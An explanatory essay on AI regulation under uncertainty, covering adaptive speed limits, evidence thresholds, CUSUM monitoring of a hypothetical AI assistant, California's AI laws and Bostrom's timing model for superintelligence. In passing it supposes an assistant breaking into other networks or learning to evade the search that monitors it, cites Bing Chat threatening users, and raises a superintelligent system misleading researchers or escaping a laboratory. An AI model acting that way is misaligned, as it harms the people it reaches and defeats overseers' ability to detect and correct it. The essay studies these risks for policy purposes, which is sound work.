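People learn about real AI systems in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model where a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period. The technology is either good, so more of it is better, or bad, so more of it is worse. Scaling up and the passage of time both provide evidence about which it is. The two kinds of evidence can interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a technology for several years.

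The regulator's job is difficult partly because the firm can never scale back down, so a mistake is permanent. The firm may also know more than the regulator, and its interests differ from society's because it bears too little of the harm if the technology is bad or gains disproportionately if it is good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap for each date at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm may expand more slowly and pays no tax below the cap.

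They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's within the limits of the model. The idea behind the proof is that if the firm expands up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen, and if the firm holds back, it must see a reason for caution that outweighs its profits. Since the firm is more inclined to take risks than society is, that reason is good enough for society too.

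They also show that, of the policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit would give the regulator no reason to abandon it later. A tax that rises as the firm approaches the cap, for example, could make the firm stop too early, and the regulator would then do better to remove it. A firm that expected this might change its plans to influence the later rules.

A speed limit for the assistant might allow one million tasks in the first month and double the allowance each month as long as audits find nothing. After five months the company would have completed 31 million tasks, and a flaw that occurs once in ten million tasks would have had a 95 percent chance of appearing. A small pilot of constant size would take two and a half years to reach that point. If the company still needed a month to respond, it could expect at most about three further break-ins in the sixth month, compared with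 ten if it had started at 100 million tasks a month.

The main result concerns learning alone, but Koh and Sanguanmoo note that time also allows people to reduce the danger, for example through safety research or new laws. They extend the model so that a bad technology can become a good one. This change is no more likely, and may be less likely, when the technology is already in wide use. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, with the cap adjusted for the chance that the technology improves.

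The guarantee covers the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. The model has only one firm, so it cannot show what happens if a rival outside the regulator's reach goes faster. The regulator must also judge how the harms and benefits grow with scale, which is much of what people disagree about. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. These are large omissions for AI, because a cap on computing power or the number of users may not track the danger closely.

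In 2023 a well-known open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called on companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the call was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal.

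In hindsight, we can see what people learned, but a good outcome does not prove that the risk was worth taking on the evidence available in 2023. The letter also asked companies only to stop training larger models, so people would have kept learning from the use of GPT-4 during the pause. They would have missed only what they could learn by building its successors.

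## How much evidence to require before acting

People who call an intervention premature usually mean the evidence for it was too weak. How strong the evidence must be depends on how common the danger is and how much harm the intervention does.

Suppose that 1 percent of AI systems are dangerous, meaning they will cause serious harm if nobody intervenes. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous systems but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe systems. Only 90 of the 585 flagged systems are dangerous, so a flagged system has about a 15 percent chance of being dangerous.

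More than five in six alarms are therefore false, even though the test sounds accurate. But the chance that an alarm is correct, about 15 percent, is above the 10 percent threshold in the running example, so intervening on a flagged system has a lower expected loss (11.1) than leaving it alone (15.4).

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before the test, the odds that a system is dangerous are 1 to 99. A dangerous system is 18 times as likely as a safe one to set off the test (90 percent against 5 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. If *π* is the probability of danger before the evidence arrives, the evidence justifies intervening when its likelihood ratio is above

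[*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)] ÷ [*π* / (1 − *π*)].

The table applies this to three interventions, each of which averts 80 percent of a loss of 100. The starting probability is 1 percent.

| Cost of intervening | Threshold probability | Likelihood ratio required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 10% | 11 |
| 40 | 50% | 99 |

How much evidence is enough depends on the action. Almost any sign of danger justifies the cheapest measure, such as better logging. One flag, with its likelihood ratio of 18, also justifies the restriction that costs 8, but not a halt that costs 40. A second flag from an independent test would raise the probability of danger to 77 percent and justify the halt as well. If the second test raised no flag, the probability would fall to 2 percent.

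The starting probability matters just as much. If only one system in 1,000 is dangerous, a flag raises the probability to less than 2 percent, and justifying the restriction that costs 8 would require a ratio of 111. If one in 20 is dangerous, a ratio of about 2 is enough. Experts who agree on what a test result means can therefore still disagree about whether to act on it if they start from different guesses about how common the danger is.

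### Adding up weak evidence

A company that monitors its assistant gets a stream of results, and each may be too weak to settle anything. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for factories that wanted to know when a machine had begun to turn out faulty goods. Statisticians call it CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The inspector adds up the evidence, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and acts when it reaches a fixed boundary. In symbols, the total after observation *n* is

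*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + log[*f*₁(*x*ₙ) / *f*₀(*x*ₙ)]),

where *f*₁(*x*ₙ) is the probability of the observation if the danger has begun and *f*₀(*x*ₙ) is its probability if it has not. The fraction is the likelihood ratio again, and taking logarithms allows the inspector to add ratios instead of multiplying them.

Suppose the company searches the assistant's records once a week for suspicious behaviour. While the assistant is safe, the search finds something in 20 percent of weeks. Once the assistant starts trying to break into other machines, the search finds something in 80 percent of weeks. A suspicious week is four times as likely if the assistant is dangerous, and a clear week is four times as likely if it is safe. The company can keep a running total, adding 1 for each suspicious week and subtracting 1 for each clear week, without letting the total fall below zero.

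| Boundary | Average time to a false alarm if the assistant is safe | Average delay once the danger begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| 3 | 135 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| 4 | 560 weeks | 6.1 weeks |
| 5 | 2,265 weeks | 7.8 weeks |

Each step up makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds less than two weeks of delay. In general, raising the boundary makes false alarms exponentially rarer, because a safe assistant reaches it only through an unlikely run of suspicious weeks. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the boundary, because suspicious weeks are normal for a dangerous assistant and its total rises at a steady rate.

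The reset keeps a good record from hiding a new danger. Without it, the total would be about −31 after a safe year, and if a danger began the next day, the total would take another year just to return to zero.

How high a company should set the boundary depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that the danger will begin, that it would have done 10 units of harm by the time the total reached 3, and that each false alarm does 8 units of harm. Raising the boundary from 3 to 4 prevents about 2.3 units of harm a year from false alarms. If the harm from the danger doubles every six months, the extra delay adds about 0.1 units a year, so the higher boundary is clearly better. If it doubles every week, it more than triples during the delay, which adds about 4.3 units a year. The company should then keep the lower boundary and accept a false alarm every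 two or three years.

CUSUM works only if the company knows roughly what the evidence would look like in both cases. The company could estimate this by planting break-ins in its records and counting how many its search finds, but it can't do this for a kind of danger nobody has thought of. The method also assumes that each week's errors are independent of other weeks' errors. That assumption would fail if the assistant had learned to avoid whatever the search looks for.

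### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

Evidence about a new technology's effects may arrive only when it is too late to use it. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its effects well until it is extensively developed and widely used. By then industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

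Bengio and colleagues describe the AI form of this problem, an evidence dilemma in which evidence about AI risks lags behind the technology. Some of their examples fit Collingridge's account closely. In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The retrained models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Such harm may become visible only when people use the model.

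But some of the missing evidence already exists. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Collingridge was concerned with facts that nobody knows yet, but a government can get facts that a company already has by requiring disclosure, without waiting for the technology to spread.

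Evidence can also go out of date while a government is using it. Several laws identify the models they cover by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, so a model below the legal threshold may be more capable than legislators expected.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that the case for a strong intervention may weaken as evidence accumulates. They draw an analogy to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best when few people are infected, which is also when governments know least about the disease. By the time governments know much more, the disease is widespread and closing borders achieves little.

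The threshold rule gives the same result. Suppose that while officials gather evidence, the probability of harm rises from 12 to 40 percent, but the share of the loss that an intervention would avert falls from 80 to 15 percent. The threshold then rises from 10 to 53 percent, so intervention is no longer justified, although the danger is much better established. The analogy fits AI only where a danger spreads, and Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks from systems with few connections to others.

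### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have long argued about what governments should do when a danger is serious but unproven. Many appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions.

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is compatible with the threshold rule, which doesn't require certainty either. The weak version rules out one bad argument for delay, but it doesn't establish which measures are worth their cost.

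The strong version of the precautionary principle requires regulation whenever an activity might do serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation would be costly. Some formulations require the developer to show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. In terms of the threshold rule, the strong version sets the threshold at zero.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing:

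1. The principle forbids any step that carries a possible risk of serious harm.
2. Regulation carries such risks too. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from side effects, for example, but some people die while they wait for a medicine that works.
3. Declining to regulate also carries risks, which is why people wanted to regulate.
4. The principle therefore forbids regulating and forbids not regulating.

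Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Someone who thinks only of break-ins will conclude that precaution requires switching the AI assistant off, while someone who thinks only of the hospitals that depend on it will conclude the opposite.

The best reply is that a government should hold the remedy to the same standard as the danger, an idea the philosopher Daniel Steel develops in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). The government first decides how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, to justify precaution. It then checks whether the remedy would itself create a harm that meets this standard. Suppose the standard is credible evidence of mass deaths, and the remedy is to block a model's answers about pathogens. The risk that the model would help someone make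 a biological weapon may meet the standard. If it does, the principle supports blocking the answers, because the inconvenience to most users does not meet the standard. Steel adds that the government should choose the least burdensome remedy that works.

This reply avoids Sunstein's deadlock in many cases, but the government now has to decide what counts as credible evidence, which the strong version was supposed to make unnecessary. The deadlock can also return when the stakes are extreme. If the loss in the running example were a million times larger, the threshold would fall from 10 percent to one in ten million. Speculative dangers would easily pass it, including those from regulation, such as the chance that a halt in one country gives a reckless government the lead.

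*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which it considers part of general international law. The paper acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, only general agreement that it isn't zero. Its statement of the principle is close to the weak version, which supports the claim that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction but doesn't establish which regulation states owe their citizens. To establish that, the paper would need to show that a particular measure reduces the risk without creating a comparable one.

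### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

Critics of precaution often cite an American vaccination campaign against an epidemic that never came. In February 1976, a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and it had infected other recruits there. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

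Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, in 11 weeks. The virus never caused an outbreak outside Fort Dix, but doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. A national investigation found 532 people who had developed the syndrome after a recent vaccination. It estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases in total.

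The alarm was false, but that alone does not make the decision wrong. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans when the population was half as large, so a repeat might have killed more than a million. The side effects killed a few dozen people at most. Counting only deaths, even a very small probability of a pandemic would have justified the programme. A longer trial would not have helped much, because researchers would have had to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect this rare.

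Officials had a weaker case for continuing in October. In a 1978 study for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised them for treating the production and use of the vaccine as a single decision. Manufacturers had to start in the spring, but doctors did not have to start vaccinating on a fixed date. By October, there had been no outbreak anywhere else for seven months, which included the southern hemisphere's winter. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak.

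Stockpiling the vaccine had a serious drawback because influenza can cross a country in weeks, and vaccinating a fifth of the population took 11 weeks. By the time a second outbreak appeared, the best time to act might have passed. Even so, officials could have set a date to reconsider the decision, taking into account the months that had passed without another outbreak.

### How common are false alarms?

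The most systematic search for regulatory false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both criteria: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

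In about a third of the 88 cases, the danger was real. For example, a research programme authorised by the US Congress found that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests, though some critics had dismissed it as harmless. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain. In the rest, no government had acted, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or the measure had reduced one risk while increasing another.

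Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid justified precautions. Their evidence cannot support the comparison. Most of the 88 alleged false alarms came from a few works, several of them by critics of regulation, so the list is a set of well-known complaints, not a sample of regulators' decisions. It leaves out needless rules that nobody wrote about. The missed dangers came from case studies that editors had picked for an earlier volume. Nobody can calculate the rate of either error without knowing how many decisions regulators made.

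The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low, because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all of the uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from four to more than 30. Hansen and Tickner counted the health risks of mobile phones among the uncertain cases. In 2024 a review for the World Health Organization concluded, with moderate certainty, that using mobile phones does not increase the risk of brain cancer.

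Some alarms do harm even without regulation. Hansen and Tickner excluded the scare about autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because no regulator had acted on it. But many parents refused the vaccine, and children caught measles as a result. An AI company could similarly lose customers over a rumour that its assistant is dangerous, even if no regulator acts.

The review is more convincing as a check on the critics. Writers who gave examples of needless regulation were wrong about the danger roughly a third of the time. Even a perfect count of false alarms would not settle how cautious to be, since it can be right to act on alarms when most of them are false. A regulator that waited for certainty would avoid false alarms but would often act too late.

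### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, and 16 co-authors called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wrote that governments should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting the standard too high makes the evidence harder to get.

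They first argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can fairly easily test whether a model insults a demographic group, but the subtler associations that remain after developers train the insults away are much harder to find. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

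Casper and colleagues also note that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have used calls for more research to delay regulation. Hansen and Tickner describe the same tactic and suspect it explains some of the supposed false alarms on their list. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes resistance to precaution partly to businesses that expect short-term costs and partly to scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

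This history is a reason to examine who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that the request is unreasonable. When a cancer doctor told the US Congress in the mid-1960s not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, many large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer. In 2024, there was no comparable evidence that AI models would cause mass casualties, and supporters of early regulation relied mainly on forecasts, laboratory tests and theory.

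#### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge.

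They propose 15 measures of this kind. Governments could make developers register their most advanced models, assess the risks, allow independent assessments, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. Governments could also protect employees who report violations. In February 2025, by the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety or security.

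Compulsory records matter because companies have an incentive not to keep them. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. An engineer who finds a possible flaw in an AI assistant might therefore mention it in person but not in an email. If the law requires a written risk assessment, and a court can compare it with those of other developers, leaving out the record becomes riskier for the company than keeping an honest one.

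The earlier table of likelihood ratios supports treating the two kinds of rule differently. A rule that imposes little burden requires little evidence. But a reporting rule, like other monitoring, is valuable only if somebody acts on the findings. In the watchful waiting example, catching 90 percent of real dangers in time instead of half cut the expected loss from 12.8 to 7.0. A reporting rule that made this difference would be worth up to 5.8 units.

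Casper and colleagues describe the drawback of registration as some extra paperwork and call the risk practically negligible. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent audits of every advanced model, because audits take time and expose trade secrets. More testing also produces more false alarms, and a nervous regulator may act on them. Casper and colleagues answer the worry that process rules will lead to heavier regulation by saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Their answer assumes that policymakers would interpret the information correctly. If policymakers took a flag from the test in the opening example to mean a 90 percent chance of danger, they would want to order the halt that costs 40, although the actual probability of 15 percent does not justify it.

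### California's veto and its later laws

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models, mainly those that cost more than $100 million to train. Several of the state's members of Congress opposed it, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, his veto message called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous.

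Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop a better approach. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which takes a broader view of evidence than the veto might suggest. The report notes that policymakers in medicine often give priority to randomised trials. The science of testing AI is too immature for that, so the report also accepts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and lessons from the history of other technologies. It warns that some harms could be irreversible and that early decisions can constrain later ones. It recommends that developers disclose more, outsiders be able to check their claims, whistleblowers be protected and the state collect reports of harm after release.

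Many of these recommendations also appear among the 15 measures, so by mid-2025 the two sides agreed on much of what to do next. Support has since spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that policymakers set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

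On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It kept most of the earlier bill's process rules but dropped its main substantive ones.

| Requirement for developers | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
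| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |

Weak evidence was a reasonable objection to the last requirement, which could have kept a valuable model off the market, but a poor objection to incident reports. A California governor has to sign or veto a bill of this kind as a whole, so Newsom could not approve only the reporting rules. The swine flu programme had a similar defect. In both cases, people had tied a modest preparation to a much more burdensome step, so a single decision had to cover both.

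The year's wait brought some new evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This evidence concerned mass casualties, the harm that opponents of SB 1047 had called speculative. It was still weak, since the tests had not shown that the models would provide such help, and it came from tests that the companies had chosen to run and publish.

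Waiting also deprived the state of about a year of mandatory incident reports, because SB 1047 would have taken effect at the start of 2025 and SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. No publicly known catastrophe occurred in that year, which suggests that the delay did little harm. But the reports would have revealed smaller incidents, and nobody can now say how many there were.

California was stricter where people had already come to harm. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, after parents blamed chatbots for the suicides of their teenage children. Companies that offer them must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. In these cases, at least, the state required transparency based on forecasts of harm, but regulated how a product behaves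 only after reports of deaths.

Waiting for evidence of harm before acting can work when harms arrive a few at a time, though it doesn't protect the first victims. It fails when the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe. SB 53 does not say how many incident reports, or what kind, would justify bringing back the audits or the duty to hold back a dangerous model. Kolt and colleagues find a similar gap in the EU AI Act, which leaves unclear what information would add a system to the high-risk list or remove one. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency cope badly with a technology that changes unpredictably. But a legislature that hasn't decided what evidence would justify acting can keep delaying by asking for more reports.

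## How long to halt AI development

Evidence can justify halting AI development without showing when to resume it. A short halt may end before anyone has made the next system safer, while a long one leaves people exposed to other dangers, including diseases that more capable AI might help to cure. The best length depends mostly on how quickly the danger from AI falls during the halt and on whose lives count.

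### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways a technology can be dangerous. State hazard accumulates with time spent at a given level of AI capability. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) compares them to the dangers of climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up and each stretch climbed carries some risk.

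For the company with the AI assistant, the state hazard includes the chance that the assistant breaks into a network this month. The step hazard includes the chance that the assistant's more capable successor has a worse tendency that nobody has anticipated.

During a pause, nobody advances, so there is no step hazard, but state hazard continues because people still use the existing models. The same step still lies ahead when development resumes. Suppose that today's models have a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and that moving to the next generation carries a 10 percent chance at any speed. A year's pause then adds about 2.4 percentage points of risk. The pause is worthwhile only if what people learn during it cuts the step hazard by more than about a quarter. Gan points out that slowing down has the same drawback, because it spreads the same advance over more months.

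### The basic timing rule

Suppose somebody can choose when to launch an AI system powerful enough either to cure most diseases or to kill everyone. The launch risk *P* is the probability that the launch ends in catastrophe. It starts at *P*₀, and safety research reduces it at a rate *k* per year, so after *t* years it is *P*₀e^(−*kt*). Meanwhile, people face a background hazard *m*, the yearly rate of death or disaster from causes that successful AI might remove.

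If the value of life before the launch is ignored, the aim is simply to maximise the chance of reaching a successful launch:

e^(−*mt*)(1 − *P*).

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at the rate *kP*. It also gives people more time to die first, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *m*(1 − *P*). Waiting pays as long as *kP* is larger than *m*(1 − *P*). The best moment comes when they are equal, which is when

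*P* = *m* / (*m* + *k*).

Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off in 2021. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises the model's result as a rule to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

If the launch risk starts at 30 percent and *k* is 20 percent, the best time to launch depends heavily on *m*. If *m* is 2.5 percent, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, the best time is after about 5 years, when the risk has fallen to 11 percent. If *m* counts only the background risk of human extinction, put here at 0.1 percent a year, the best time is after about 20 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.5 percent.

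| Delay | Launch risk | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives to a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 years | 11% | 79% | 89% |
| 10 years | 4% | 75% | 95% |
| 20 years | 0.5% | 60% | 97% |
| 40 years | 0.01% | 37% | 96% |

The last two columns assume the same technology but apply different moral standards. Somebody who cares only about people alive today should count deaths from old age and disease in *m*, while somebody who cares only about whether humanity has a future should leave them out, because they do not end humanity. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, since nobody knows the starting risk or how fast it would fall.

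Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a starting risk of 30 percent and *m* at 2.5 percent, waiting is pointless if *k* is below about 6 percent, because the deaths during the wait outweigh the reduction in risk. The best wait is longest, at about 5 years, when *k* is near 17 percent. It falls to two and a half years when *k* is 100 percent, because most of the work is soon done. If only extinction counts, even very slow progress can justify a long halt, with a best wait of about 125 years when *k* is 0.7 percent.

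State hazard shortens the best wait. Suppose the models in use during the halt have a 1 percent chance each year of causing human extinction, and a successful launch would end this danger. *m* then rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, and the best wait falls from about 20 years to about 9. A halt is therefore easier to sustain if it begins before existing models are very dangerous.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

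Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers have made. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, many healthy years follow. The patient might also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people now die every day.

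He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

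(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. The result also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it is a poor guide to timing. At a risk of 97 percent, launching now gives an average of 42 years of life, barely more than the 40 from never launching. If the risk fell by 20 percent a year, waiting 11 years would give an average of about 960 years.

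Bostrom therefore goes on to models in which waiting makes the launch safer. He includes the value of life before launch, which changes the rule to

*P* = (*m* − *m*₁) / (*m* + *k*),

where *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. In the 5-year illustration, this lengthens the best wait by less than two months. Valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before it lengthens the wait to almost 6 years. Aversion to risk also favours a later launch, while a large improvement in the quality of life favours an earlier one. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years. The exceptions combine a very high starting risk with slow safety progress.

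#### Pausing once the system exists

How much a halt of a given length achieves may depend on when it happens. Until a superintelligent system exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once developers have built one but not yet released it, researchers can examine it directly, run it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects safety research at that stage to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that.

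Suppose the launch risk is 30 percent and falls at 20 percent a year before the system exists, but at 200 percent a year for the first six months afterwards. A six-month pause beforehand reduces the risk to 27 percent, while the same pause afterwards reduces it to 11 percent. The same number of people die of other causes during either pause. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it.

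The burst of progress is an assumption, though a plausible one. A system capable enough to help with safety research may also be capable enough to mislead the researchers. Keeping it in a laboratory carries state hazard too, because it might escape or somebody might steal it. Bostrom thinks the world may become more dangerous when such systems are near, for example through new biological weapons, and he treats this as a reason to keep the late pause short.

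#### Letting tests decide

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. The best time to launch then depends on the test results. If the system keeps passing, it launches early, and if it keeps failing, researchers keep working to reduce the risk.

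These tests can identify very dangerous systems but not moderately dangerous ones. A system with a 20 percent risk passes 80 times as often as one with a 99 percent risk. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes only 1.125 times as often as one with a 20 percent risk, so a single pass barely distinguishes them. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

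### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the moral standard in Bostrom's paper because it counts only people who are alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. Häggström replies that this lets Bostrom, when challenged, disown the recommendations by saying that he only calculated what one moral perspective implies. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first.

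Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper mostly measures how long and how well people live, not what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should get the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, but the paper doesn't discuss consent.

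Bostrom has answered other critics who made similar points. He regards counting only existing people as one element of a more complicated ethics, an element worth studying separately. He does not claim that it is the correct standard, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He also argues that governments come closer to benefiting their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

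Both sides are partly right about governments, which spend far more on the present than on the future but treat human extinction as worse than the separate deaths of everyone now alive. Even a modest concern for the future also greatly changes how long to wait. In the 5-year illustration, a person who would give up a tenth of their own chance of living to see a successful launch could wait about 13 years, and the launch risk would then be about 2 percent instead of 11.

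Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Concern for descendants who are not yet born doesn't cancel out this way, since the paper gives those descendants no weight.

The paper's average also hides conflicts between people's interests. Under the basic rule, somebody who expects to live another 10 years should want to launch immediately, while somebody who expects another 60 should want to wait about 7 years, given the same starting risk and rate of progress. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off usually favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But everyone would face the same probability of catastrophe, and the young and healthy would be risking many more years.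 This strengthens Häggström's point about consent.

Bostrom suggests that *P* could also be the expected share of people the launch kills. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass his test. Few people would accept such a launch, which suggests that an average lifespan leaves out something important about how the years are shared.

Other critics say that ordinary medicine might extend life even without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. He thinks that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk would be very small. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much this possibility should lengthen the delay.

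Bostrom's advice to pause late does not depend on ignoring future generations. If safety research is most productive once the system exists, anyone who wants to reduce the risk has a reason to save some of the delay for that stage. His advice to move quickly until then depends much more on his moral standard. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

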